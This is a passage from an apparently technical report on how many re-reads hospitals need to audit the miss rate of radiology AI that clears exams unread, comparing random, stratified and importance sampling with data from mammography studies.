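In the last row, there are so few baseline exams, and the old rate is therefore so uncertain, that a doubling could not be detected even if the present rate were known exactly. The example hospital, with 28,800 baseline exams, needs over two and a half times as many re-reads as the simple calculation suggests.

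A larger baseline adds little work if radiologists' reports already exist for the old exams. If the baseline needs the same careful re-reading as the audit, enlarging it adds much more work. Total re-reading is then least when the baseline and the audit each use about 36,000 exams, or 72,000 in all.

The other remedy is to test the miss rate against a fixed specification instead of measuring change. Dolin and colleagues distinguish this from a test against performance before deployment. A hospital can decide to accept 0.5 misses per 1,000 and raise the alarm when the evidence shows a higher rate. The hospital chooses the limit, so the limit has no sampling error, and 18,100 re-reads are enough to detect a rate of twice the limit.

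A fixed limit tests whether the miss rate is too high, not whether it has risen. A hospital whose true rate was 0.82 from the beginning will often get an alarm, and rightly, since the AI never met the limit. If a hospital's rate doubles from 0.27 to 0.54, there usually won't be an alarm, although twice as many patients are going home with a missed finding. The fixed limit is still the better choice for a single hospital, because testing for a change requires a baseline that the hospital will probably never have.

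Dolin and colleagues' test against earlier performance also includes a margin of tolerated decline, so that a trivial worsening doesn't count. The margin is reasonable, but here it adds many re-reads. If the department tolerates a rise of a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.625 per 1,000, and still wants to catch a doubling to 1, it must distinguish 1 from 0.625 instead of from 0.5. Even with a known baseline, this takes about 34,500 re-reads, with the alarm set at 30.

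### When the sample is a large part of the cleared exams

Survey statisticians use a finite population correction to reduce the required sample size when the sample covers much of the population. An audit that re-reads every exam has no sampling error. Whether the correction applies to an audit depends on what the department wants to know.

Suppose a group of hospitals cleared 40,000 exams last year and wants to know how many of those patients had a missed finding. There would be 20 misses at the accepted rate and 40 if the rate had doubled. If the group re-reads a random 30% of the exams, each miss has a 30% chance of being in the sample. Raising an alarm when the sample contains 10 or more misses gives a false alarm rate of 4.8% and a power of 80%. This takes 12,000 re-reads instead of 18,100.

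But an audit usually has to show whether the AI has become worse, because that decides whether the hospital keeps using it. For that purpose, last year's patients are themselves a sample of the AI's performance, and the correction doesn't remove the chance variation in how many of them had a finding that the AI overlooks.

The example site clears 14,400 exams a year. If radiologists re-read every one, they would find 7.2 misses on average at the baseline rate and 14.4 after a doubling. To keep the false alarm rate under 5%, the alarm has to be set at 13 misses, which gives 68% power to detect the doubling. The site would lose all the work the AI saved and still overlook a doubling in about one year out of three. It would at least find every patient whose exam was missed and could call them back, which no sample can do.

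### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

A rule such as "re-read 5% of cleared exams" is easy to write into a contract and seems fair to large and small sites alike. But the power comes from the number of misses that the sample can be expected to contain, and so from the number of re-reads. The same 5% gives very different audits:

| Cleared exams a year | Re-reads at 5% | Alarm at | Power to detect a doubling | Share needed for 80% power |
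|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,400 (one site) | 720 | 2 | 16% | more than all of them |
| 144,000 (ten sites) | 7,200 | 8 | 43% | 12.6% |
| 432,000 (thirty sites) | 21,600 | 17 | 87% | 4.2% |

At the single site, the 720 re-reads would contain an average of 0.36 misses in a normal year and 0.72 after a doubling. Many years would turn up none in either case. An alarm set at two misses would go off falsely in 5.1% of normal years and would catch a doubling about one year in six. At this pace, the site would need 25 years to re-read 18,100 exams.

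A single site that re-read half of its cleared exams would also reach 7,200 re-reads a year, and it would have the same 43% power as ten sites re-reading 5%. The percentage re-read matters only for the narrower question about one batch of patients.

A fixed percentage also doesn't adjust for what the department counts as a miss. The single site's 720 re-reads would be more than enough to detect a doubling if it counted every actionable finding, at 15 per 1,000, but close to useless under a definition that gives 0.5 per 1,000. Choosing the sample size to give a set number of expected misses, such as nine at the baseline rate, adjusts for both the definition and the size of the site.

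Pooling sites, which the table seems to support, is right for an AI update that affects all of them equally but much weaker for a local problem. If ten equal sites share a sample of 18,100 exams and the miss rate doubles at one of them, perhaps after a scanner upgrade, the pooled rate rises by only a tenth and the chance of an alarm goes from about 4% to 8%.

### Published sample sizes

The literature on monitoring gives few sample sizes. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, included 39 sources and identified one guideline, which contained little on metrics or statistical methods. The Royal College of Radiologists leaves the sample size to each department and says that monitoring should not cancel out the productivity gained from the AI. At 0.5 misses per 1,000, a random sample large enough to detect a doubling of that rate would cancel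 out that gain at a single site.

For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Ten were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still in early evaluation. The others usually compared the AI's results with radiologists' reports, by hand and after the fact. Many said they lacked the time and staff even for that. Chow and colleagues also cite a recommendation from several international radiology societies to re-evaluate AI models at least once a year. A site with 1,200 cleared exams a month would not collect enough exams in a year, even if radiologists re-read all of them.

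Where studies do give a number of exams, it was chosen for another purpose. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform for chest X-ray AI at two NHS trusts. They required at least 383 X-rays for each patient or image characteristic, such as an age group, and rounded this up to 400. The 383 comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion and corresponds to a margin of error of five percentage points either way. They set the proportion to 0.5, which is the cautious choice when nothing is known about it because it gives the largest variance.

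That is reasonable for testing whether the platform could detect shifts in the images, in the AI's outputs and in how often readers agreed with the AI. For misses, however, a five-point margin is 50 per 1,000, a hundred times the rate in question, and assuming a proportion of 0.5 is no longer cautious. Using the same formula with a proportion of 0.0005 and a margin of half that, a department would need about 30,700 exams.

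*Development and validation of multivariable machine learning algorithms* addresses a closer problem, ruling out cancer in patients whom GPs had referred urgently. The researchers wanted at least 99% of the patients they ruled out to be free of cancer. They calculated that 300 such patients would put the lower confidence limit within two percentage points of that figure, a margin equivalent to 20 missed cancers per 1,000 patients ruled out.

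A study at Guy's and St Thomas' in London based the size of its random sample on the radiologists' workload. It tested an Aidoc AI that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs on CT scans (*Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*). Two consultants reviewed all 93 scans that the AI had flagged and a random sample of 107 from the roughly 4,950 it had not. The team had no funding and too few staff, so it limited the review to 200 scans to protect the radiologists' work–life balance. When calculating results for the whole group, it assumed that every unreviewed negative was correct.

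That assumption makes a large difference. Even if none of the 107 scans had contained a missed clot, the true rate could have been as high as 28 per 1,000 by the rule of three, or about 135 missed clots among the unreviewed scans.

The next table shows how often random samples of these sizes would contain any miss at all at the rates in the worked example.

| Source of the number | Exams or patients | Chance of at least one miss at 0.5 per 1,000 | After a doubling |
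|---|---|---|---|
| *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* | 107 | 5% | 10% |
| *Development and validation of multivariable machine learning algorithms* | 300 | 14% | 26% |
| Luis and colleagues | 383 | 17% | 32% |

A department that borrowed any of these numbers for its audit would most likely find nothing, whether or not the AI had become worse.

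## How does sampling by AI score reduce the number of re-reads?

An enriched sample takes more of the exams that scored just under the clearance threshold, where a department expects more misses.

Sampling by AI score saves more re-reads when a department wants to detect a rise in the miss rate than when it wants to measure the rate. If misses cluster near the threshold as strongly as in the example below, re-reading only the highest-scoring tenth of cleared exams can detect a doubling of the miss rate with about 3,000 re-reads instead of 18,100. For measuring the miss rate, the best enriched sample reduces re-reads by only 38%. Misses clustered less in Norwegian screening data, where the same calculation gives a reduction of 2% to 20%.

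### Strata and sampling weights

An enriched sample starts by dividing the cleared exams into strata, here bands of AI scores. Suppose the misses fall into three strata like this:

| Stratum | Share of cleared exams | Share of misses | Misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of scores | 10% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Middle three tenths | 30% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Lowest six tenths | 60% | 10% | 0.083 |

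The department chooses a sampling rate for each stratum and draws a random sample at that rate. If it re-reads a larger share of the top tenth than of the other strata, the sample will contain proportionally more misses than the cleared exams as a whole, so it has to correct for this with sampling weights. An exam's sampling weight is the number of cleared exams in its stratum divided by the number re-read there.

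For example, a group of hospitals might have 100,000 cleared exams, of which its radiologists re-read 3,500 from the top tenth by AI score, 4,300 from the next three tenths and 3,500 from the lowest six tenths. Each re-read exam represents 2.9 cleared exams in the top stratum, 7.0 in the middle and 17.1 in the lowest. If the radiologists find 11 misses in the top stratum, 2 in the middle and none in the lowest, the estimated total is 11 × 2.9 + 2 × 7.0, or about 45 misses, which is 0.45 per 1,000 cleared exams. Without these weights, 13 misses in 11,300 re-reads would overstate the rate as 1.15 per 1,000.

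In symbols, let *W*ₕ be the share of cleared exams that belong to stratum *h*, *n*ₕ the number re-read there and *x*ₕ the number of misses found. The estimate is

miss rate = 1,000 × Σ *W*ₕ*x*ₕ/*n*ₕ.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true rate over many repeated samples, as long as the department re-reads some exams from every stratum. This holds even if the AI score is poor. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but cannot bias the result, because a person still decides each sampled case.

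The weights make the estimate sensitive to a single miss in an exam with a low AI score. If the radiologists had found one miss in the lowest stratum, the estimate would have risen from 0.45 to 0.63 per 1,000.

### How many exams to re-read in each stratum

The best split is the one that gives the estimate the smallest variance. With *p*ₕ for the true proportion of misses in a stratum, the variance is

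Σ *W*ₕ²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ.

One more re-read in a stratum lowers the variance of the estimate by about *W*ₕ²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the department could improve the estimate by moving a re-read to the stratum with the larger reduction. The reduction is therefore the same in every stratum at the best split, which makes the number of re-reads *n*ₕ proportional to *W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), the stratum's size times its standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

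When misses are rare, the standard deviation is almost exactly √*p*ₕ, so an exam's chance of selection should rise with the square root of its risk of being a miss. An exam in the top tenth is 36 times as likely to be a miss as one in the lowest six tenths, so the department should re-read it six times as often. This puts 31% of the re-reads in the top tenth, 38% in the middle three tenths and 31% in the lowest six tenths.

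If *M*ₕ is stratum *h*'s share of all misses, Neyman allocation needs (Σ√(*W*ₕ*M*ₕ))² times as many re-reads as a random sample of the same precision. In the example this is (√0.06 + √0.09 + √0.06)² = 0.62, so 11,300 enriched re-reads are as precise as 18,100 random ones. The formula does not include the baseline miss rate, so a chest X-ray department with 3 misses per 1,000 would also save 38% if its misses were spread over the strata in the same way.

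Too much enrichment can erase the savings or even increase the number of re-reads. Sampling in direct proportion to risk is exactly as precise as a random sample of the same size. This would put 60% of re-reads in the top tenth, 30% in the middle and 10% in the lowest six tenths, matching where the misses are. The large weights on the few exams re-read elsewhere cancel the gain in the top tenth. With 90% of re-reads in the top tenth and 5% in each of the other two groups, the department would need three times as many re-reads as with a random sample to reach the same precision.

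Re-reading the same percentage of every stratum, called proportional allocation, saves only about 26 of the 18,100 re-reads in the example, or 0.15%. It removes only the variance between strata, and when even the worst stratum has 3 misses per 1,000, nearly all the variance is within strata. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) recommend proportional allocation as the safe default for testing image classifiers. Stratified sampling made their estimates up to ten times as efficient, but their classifiers' errors were far more common than misses in screening.

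The department can also adjust Neyman's rule for reading time. If an exam in stratum *h* takes time *c*ₕ to re-read, the department divides that stratum's sampling rate by √*c*ₕ. Exams near the threshold may well take longer, because more of them have something that needs a second look or adjudication. If they take twice as long as the others, the best split saves 28% of the reading time, compared with 38% when all exams take equally long.

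### Sampling without strata

Importance sampling does the same thing without dividing the exams into bands. Each cleared exam's chance of selection depends on its score, and each miss found counts as one divided by that chance. A miss in an exam that had a one-in-five chance of being re-read counts as five misses.

The square-root rule still applies if the score is a true probability. AI scores usually aren't true probabilities, so people raise the score to a power between 0 and 1 and sample in proportion to the result. A power of 0 gives a random sample, and a higher power concentrates the re-reads on the exams with the highest scores.

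The main danger is that one exam can carry an extreme weight. Suppose the lowest-scoring exams have a one-in-1,000 chance of selection and a radiologist finds a miss in one of them. That exam adds 1,000 to the estimated number of misses. At the example site, with 14,400 cleared exams a year, it would raise the estimated miss rate by 69 per 1,000. A department can avoid this by setting a minimum chance of selection. Using strata has the same effect, because every exam in a score band has the same chance of selection.

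### Why detection needs so many fewer re-reads than measurement

A department can detect a doubling of the miss rate without knowing the overall rate. It can count the misses in any fixed kind of sample, without weighting them, and compare the count with the number expected at the baseline rate. As with a random sample, the test requires about nine expected misses at the baseline rate and an alarm at 15. In the top tenth of AI scores, at 3 misses per 1,000 exams, that takes about 3,000 re-reads.

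This works if misses double in every stratum. The next table compares several ways of dividing the re-reads among the strata, for both purposes. The last column shows how many exams the AI must have cleared for the strata to contain enough exams for detection.

| Share of re-reads in top, middle and lowest stratum | Re-reads to match the precision of 18,100 random ones | Re-reads to detect an even doubling | Cleared exams needed for detection |
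|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% (as in a random sample) | 18,100 | 18,100 | 18,100 |
| 31%, 38%, 31% (Neyman) | 11,300 | 7,900 | 24,500 |
| One third each | 11,400 | 7,600 | 25,300 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 18,100 | 4,600 | 27,700 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 55,500 | 3,300 | 29,800 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | impossible | 3,000 | 30,200 |

Moving more re-reads to the top tenth always helps detection as long as the rise is even, because each re-read is more likely to find a miss there. To measure the miss rate, however, the department also has to account for the 40% of misses outside the top tenth. Even if it knew the exact miss rate in the top tenth without re-reading any exams there, it would still need to re-read 5,400 lower-scoring exams to match the precision of the random sample. Those exams would contain fewer than two misses on average.

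The department also can't estimate the overall miss rate from the top tenth alone unless it assumes that this tenth still holds 60% of the misses. If the AI starts to miss more abnormalities that it scores very low, the number of misses found in the top tenth won't change.

Enrichment reduces the number of re-reads but makes the audit take longer. The 3,000 re-reads come only from the top tenth of cleared exams by AI score, so the site must clear about 30,000 exams to find them. The example site takes 25 months to clear that many, compared with 15 months for the 18,100 it would need if it re-read every cleared exam.

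### Do misses really cluster near the threshold?

The 60%, 30% and 10% in the example are assumptions, and a Swedish study found stronger clustering. In *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms*, Dembrower, Wåhlin and Liu (2020) simulated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the lowest-scoring mammograms. The software came from Lunit, according to Ridley in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*. The sample had 6,817 healthy women, weighted to represent the screening population, and 547 women with breast cancer. Screening had found 347 of the cancers, and the other 200 were interval cancers.

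Clearing the 60% of exams with the lowest AI scores would have missed none of the 347 screen-detected cancers. Clearing 70% would have missed one (0.3%), and clearing 80% would have missed nine (2.6%). Eight of those nine would have been in the highest-scoring eighth of the cleared exams.

With only nine misses, the confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.0% to 4.3% for the 0.3% estimate and from 1.1% to 5.4% for the 2.6% estimate. The study also counted a cancer as missed only if radiologists had found it at that screening.

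Norwegian data give a less favourable picture. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran Transpara, the software later used in the Córdoba trial, on 99,489 old screening exams. It gives each exam a score from 1 to 10, and its maker classes scores of 1 to 7 as low risk. These are the cancers at each score:

| AI score | Exams | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
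|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,378 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 7,637 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 9,562 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 8,961 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 8,612 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 7,661 | 2 | 13 |
| 7 | 7,636 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 8,510 | 21 | 20 |
| 9 | 10,126 | 29 | 24 |
| 10 | 10,406 | 617 | 87 |

If the AI cleared exams scored 1 to 7, it would miss 21 screen-detected cancers in 70,447 exams, or 0.3 per 1,000. Exams scored 7 make up about a tenth of these but contain only 4 of the 21 cancers. The number of cancers hardly rises with the score from 1 to 7. It rises sharply at 8, but a radiologist would already read those exams.

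If the AI cleared exams with scores of 1 to 9 instead, the cleared exams would include 71 screen-detected cancers, 29 of them with a score of 9. With this higher threshold, more cancers that the AI rated as somewhat suspicious would fall just below the cutoff.

Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, found the same pattern in 122,969 exams from another part of Norway. Of 752 screen-detected cancers, 17 had scores of 1 to 5, 16 had scores of 6 or 7, and 66 had scores of 8 or 9. Exams scored 8 or 9 would therefore hold two thirds of the misses if scores 1 to 9 were cleared, and exams scored 6 or 7 would hold about half if only scores 1 to 7 were cleared.

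The next table applies the formulas for the worked example to the Swedish data and Bergan and colleagues' counts. Each row uses three strata. When the AI clears Norwegian exams with scores up to 9, the strata are scores 9, 6–8 and 1–5. When it clears scores up to 7, they are 7, 4–6 and 1–3. Savings are relative to a random sample, and the last column assumes that radiologists re-read only the top stratum.

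| Data | Top stratum's share of cleared exams | Its share of misses | Saving when measuring the rate | Saving when detecting an even doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 60% | 38% | 83% |
| Dembrower and colleagues, lowest 80% cleared | 12.5% | 89% | up to 80% | 86% |
| Bergan and colleagues, scores 1–9 cleared | 11% | 41% | 20% | 72% |
| – with interval cancers | 11% | 30% | 9% | 62% |
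| Bergan and colleagues, scores 1–7 cleared | 11% | 19% | 3% | 43% |
| – with interval cancers | 11% | 13% | 2% | 16% |

These savings are somewhat optimistic because the same few cancers were used to choose the best split and to calculate the savings. The 80% in the Swedish row is also correct only if the lowest stratum contains no misses. Neyman's rule would then allocate no re-reads to that stratum, so a department that followed it literally would not find any misses that were there.

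As in Hovda and colleagues' study, the true figure is somewhere between the rows with and without interval cancers. Even so, enrichment seems to help least when the threshold is cautious, because the cancers left among the cleared exams are mostly ones that the AI can barely tell from normal tissue.

### Choosing the split without knowing where the misses are

Neyman allocation requires the miss rate in each stratum, which is what the audit is meant to measure, so the rates must be estimated beforehand. Fogliato and colleagues warn that if these estimates are wrong, Neyman allocation can be less precise than random sampling, as it was in some of their experiments.

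A radiology department that samples by AI score could easily need more re-reads than it would with a random sample. Suppose it expects its misses to follow the pattern in the worked example and takes 31% of its re-reads from the top stratum, 38% from the middle and 31% from the lowest. If its misses are actually distributed like the screen-detected cancers in Norwegian exams with scores of 1 to 7, it will need 13% more re-reads than a random sample to reach the same precision.

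Wei and colleagues suggest estimating the rates from a pilot sample. In their study of online comments, they labelled 50 comments in each of eight strata and added one invented positive and one invented negative to each, so that no stratum had an estimated rate of zero. This worked for them because several per cent of the comments were positive. Among cleared exams with 0.5 misses per 1,000, a pilot of 400 would contain 0.2 misses on average. Most such pilots would contain none, so every stratum would get the same estimate of 1 in 52, based entirely on the invented cases, and the department would end up with proportional allocation.

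Old exams that radiologists have already reported are a better source, but the example site's two years of them contain only about 14 misses. The split doesn't have to be exact, though. In the worked example, putting a third of the re-reads in each stratum requires only about 1% more re-reads than the best split.

A cautious department could draw half its re-reads at random and divide the other half among AI-score groups by Neyman's rule. This would still take 31% fewer re-reads than a fully random sample if the worked example is right, but about the same number if the Norwegian pattern holds.

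### Experiments outside radiology

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared these designs on six datasets for which they already knew every correct answer. They repeatedly drew small samples, estimated the classifier's error rate from each, and measured how far the estimates were from the true rate.

Besides random, stratified and importance sampling, they tested stratified importance sampling, which gives each stratum a share of the sample proportional to its size and then favours the more suspicious cases within each stratum. They used proportional allocation instead of Neyman's rule because estimating the variances that the rule requires would itself take many labelled cases, a problem a hospital would also face.

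The table gives efficiency relative to random sampling. A value of 8 means that a random sample would need about eight times as many labelled cases to be equally precise.

| Dataset | Errors per 1,000 | Cases labelled | Stratified | Importance | Stratified importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed industrial system | 4.4 | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Images of handwritten digits (MNIST) | 9.9 | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
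| Breast cancer cell measurements | 24.6 | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Pen-written digits | 37.8 | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 188.3 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit card defaults | 188.8 | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The combination was usually the best of the three, but it did worse than plain importance sampling on the pen-written digits, and also on the industrial system when the sample grew to 2,500. On MNIST, an adaptive form of importance sampling, which adjusts the chances of selection as labels come in, did better still, with an efficiency of 10.3 at 100 cases and 12.8 at 1,400.

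Stratifying can fail to help if the risky cases aren't sampled more heavily. In the MNIST row, the researchers grouped the images by the digit the classifier had predicted and sampled each group in proportion to its size, which gave no gain. An audit could stratify by something other than the score, such as the hospital or the scanner, and sample by score within each stratum. If the strata are bands of scores, sampling each in proportion to its size loses most of the benefit of sampling by score.

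Gains of six to nine times are unlikely for cleared exams. Even the lowest error rate in the table is nearly nine times the 0.5 per 1,000 in the worked example. More importantly, these classifiers were sampled across their whole range of scores, including the cases with the most uncertain classifications. In radiology, the AI has already sent such exams to a radiologist. In Bergan and colleagues' data, 617 of the 688 screen-detected cancers had a score of 10, so an audit of cleared exams would never include them.

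Wei and colleagues' study is closer to an audit of cleared exams because it looked for toxic comments that an automatic filter had missed. The researchers built a simple keyword filter for comments on news sites. Of 1.7 million comments, 5.9% were toxic, as were 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter. The researchers aimed to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence.

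They trained a language model to score the comments and used the scores to form the strata. The best designs needed about half as many labels as a random sample, and the worst needed just as many as a random sample. Strata with equal numbers of comments worked better than strata with equal ranges of scores. Using more strata did not help when toxic comments were rarer, because each stratum then had too few pilot labels to estimate its variance.

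They then looked for personal attacks in six Reddit forums, where the estimated rates ranged from 1.5% to 7%. The savings were 15% to 42%, even though the model was trained on a different forum. These savings are similar to the 38% in the worked example and considerably larger than most of the Norwegian figures.

One reason may be that the model that scored the comments was separate from the filter and much more capable. A hospital that samples by the AI's own score relies on the same algorithm that made the mistake. Fogliato and colleagues also got better results when a stronger second model formed the strata, so a hospital might gain more from scoring its cleared exams with another company's software.

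Their sample sizes also show that very low rates are hard to measure. A random sample would need about 96,000 labels to estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth of its true value. The same formula gives 192,000 labels at 0.5 per 1,000. Neyman allocation in the worked example would reduce the 192,000 to about 120,000, which is still more than eight years of cleared exams at the example site. A single hospital can realistically hope to detect a large rise in its miss rate, but not to measure the rate this closely.

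### Combining re-reads with the AI's predictions

An audit can use AI scores to choose which exams a radiologist re-reads, and it can also use the scores of the exams that nobody re-reads. Suppose a calibrated score gives each cleared exam a predicted probability of being a miss. Adding up these probabilities would estimate the number of misses without any re-reading, but the estimate would be wrong whenever the probabilities were inaccurate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that treating predictions as observations raises the false alarm rate.

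Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small labelled sample to correct the predictions. If *g* is an exam's predicted probability and *z* is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimated proportion is

λ × (average *g* in exams not re-read) + (average of *z* − λ*g* in re-read exams).

The last term measures the error in the predictions and corrects for it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with a random sample, this makes the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are biased. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions, and at λ = 0 it uses only the re-reads. The original method fixed λ at 1, but inaccurate predictions could then make the confidence interval wider than one based on the re-reads alone. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data to avoid this.

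The method hardly helps when misses are rare. Suppose the predictions for all cleared exams average 0.5 misses per 1,000, and radiologists find 18 misses in a random sample of 18,100 re-reads. The predictions for the sampled exams add up to about nine misses, so the radiologists found about nine more than predicted, and the correction is 0.5 per 1,000. The estimate is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 per 1,000, the same as dividing the 18 misses by the 18,100 re-reads.

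The predictions only correct for chance variation in how many high-scoring exams are in the sample. To do more, they would have to single out exams that are very likely to be misses, and the AI would not have cleared such exams. If the predictions are the stratum rates in the worked example, the saving is 0.15%, the same as with proportional allocation. This is because, as Fogliato and colleagues explain, prediction-powered inference for an average is the same as an older survey method, the difference estimator, and its gain depends on how much of the variation in errors the predictions explain.

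Predictions are more useful for deciding which exams to re-read. Zrnic and Candès proposed using them this way in 2024 and called it active inference, according to *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). For a miss rate, active inference amounts to importance sampling with a correction from the predictions.

Rare events also cause problems for this method. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) tests a recent version and reports severe undercoverage on one dataset of rare events, meaning that the confidence intervals missed the true value much more often than they should have.

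An enriched sample can produce intervals that are too narrow. In the worked example, the 3,500 re-reads in the lowest six tenths contain 0.29 misses on average, so about three audits in four find none there. The usual variance formula then treats the miss rate in this stratum as zero, with no uncertainty. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 0.86 per 1,000. Because the stratum holds 60% of the cleared exams, that would add 0.51 per 1,000 to the overall rate, slightly more than the baseline.

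## Which misses would a score-enriched sample overlook?

A score-enriched sample overlooks most confident misses, which are abnormal exams that the AI scored very low. The sample is chosen using scores from the same algorithm that made the mistakes, so it includes few exams that the algorithm scored as clearly normal. This matters little if misses become more common at every score, but a rise confined to the lowest scores can go unnoticed.

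### When the whole rise is among the lowest scores

Suppose the miss rate in the three-stratum example doubles from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000, and all the additional misses are in the lowest-scoring 60% of exams. The miss rate in that stratum rises elevenfold, from 0.083 to 0.92 per 1,000, while the rates in the other two strata don't change. The lowest stratum's share of all misses rises from 10% to 55%.

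If the additional misses are all outside the top tenth of scores, an audit that re-reads 3,000 exams from that tenth will still find about nine misses on average. Its alarm, set at 15 misses, has about a 4% chance of going off, the same as if nothing had changed. Re-reading more of the top tenth doesn't help. A random sample of 18,100 exams has 80% power to detect the increase wherever the additional misses are.

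Sampling weights correct for this only on average. Suppose a group of hospitals has 100,000 cleared exams and re-reads 5,400 from the top tenth and 300 from each of the other strata. Each re-read exam in the lowest stratum then stands for 200 cleared exams. After the rise, about two audits in three will find no misses outside the top tenth, and their estimates will be about 0.3 per 1,000, lower than the old rate. Finding one miss in the lowest stratum adds 2 per 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 2.3. Over many audits the estimates would average 1 per 1,000, but most single audits would be far off.

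The one miss found among the 300 exams from the lowest stratum is a good reason to re-read more exams from that stratum, and should not be dismissed as a quirk of the weighting. At the baseline rate, a sample of that size would have only a 2.5% chance of containing any miss.

The Neyman split, a milder form of enrichment, also does worse after this rise. It was the best split for the original pattern of misses, but it would now need 28% more re-reads than a random sample to measure the miss rate equally well.

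### How confident misses arise

Developers usually train an AI on broad labels such as "fracture", which cover several kinds of finding. If one kind is rare or faint in the training images, the AI can score it low while doing well on the label as a whole. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One model they studied detected 98.1% of hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

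Their best-known example is pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed the cases a chest X-ray model had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. The model's AUC (the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it) was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 didn't show that the model did worse on untreated patients, who were in the most danger.

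Those were early research models, but the problem persists. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts and used a clustering program to sort 22,281 X-rays into 15 groups. The model's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, but only from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded data, such as age, race or the direction of the X-ray beam. Two of the clustered groups both included many patients with tubes or other devices, yet sensitivity differed between them by 24 percentage points, which the recorded data could not explain.

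The range of 10% to 98% probably overstates the problem, because the clustering program used the model's own predictions. The program tended to group together X-rays that the model called negative, and any such group will have low sensitivity.

A change of scanner can lower the scores of many exams at once. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran an AI from the company iCAD on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. Among cancers found at screening, the median score out of 100 was 75 on Siemens machines and 74 on GE machines, but only 28 on Philips machines. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

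With one threshold for all three makes of mammography machine, the AI would have failed to flag 16 of the 115 screen-detected cancers. Twelve of the 16 were on Philips machines, which had taken only a quarter of the mammograms. A separate threshold for Philips reduced those twelve misses to eight.

Scores can also shift upwards. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI at two London screening services without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using older images, and it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. This was more than they intended, and they adjusted the threshold after about two weeks.

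Software updates can cause confident misses too. When *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulated an update that sharpened a scanner's images, the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly. An update to the AI can worsen its results on some exams while improving them on average. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of Transpara on 737 screen-detected cancers. The newer version raised 58 cancers to the top score of 10 but lowered 11 from 10. Both radiologists had found 3 of those 11 suspicious.

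### Could a radiologist see the low-scoring cancers?

A cancer that the AI confidently cleared matters to an audit only if a re-reader could find it. Hovda and colleagues set a threshold that cleared 70% of exams. The exams just under it, between the 50% and 70% marks, contained 80% of the screen-detected cancers among the cleared exams, but only 45% of the interval cancers. Enrichment would therefore work well for screen-detected cancers, which radiologists had already seen, but much less well for interval cancers.

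Both radiologists had rated 12 of the 107 screen-detected cancers at least "intermediate" for suspicion, and the researchers thought the AI should most likely have scored these higher. That is one such cancer in about 59,000 cleared exams.

Many interval cancers with low scores were not visible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists review 46 interval cancers, knowing where each tumour was. Transpara had scored 19 of these cancers from 1 to 7. In 12 of the 19, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer that warranted a recall. Seven of the eight obvious cancers had scored 8 or higher.

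In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) found much the same with iCAD's software. Only 2 of the 37 interval cancers that radiologists could see in retrospect had scored below 10 out of 100, compared with 37 of the 82 they could not see.

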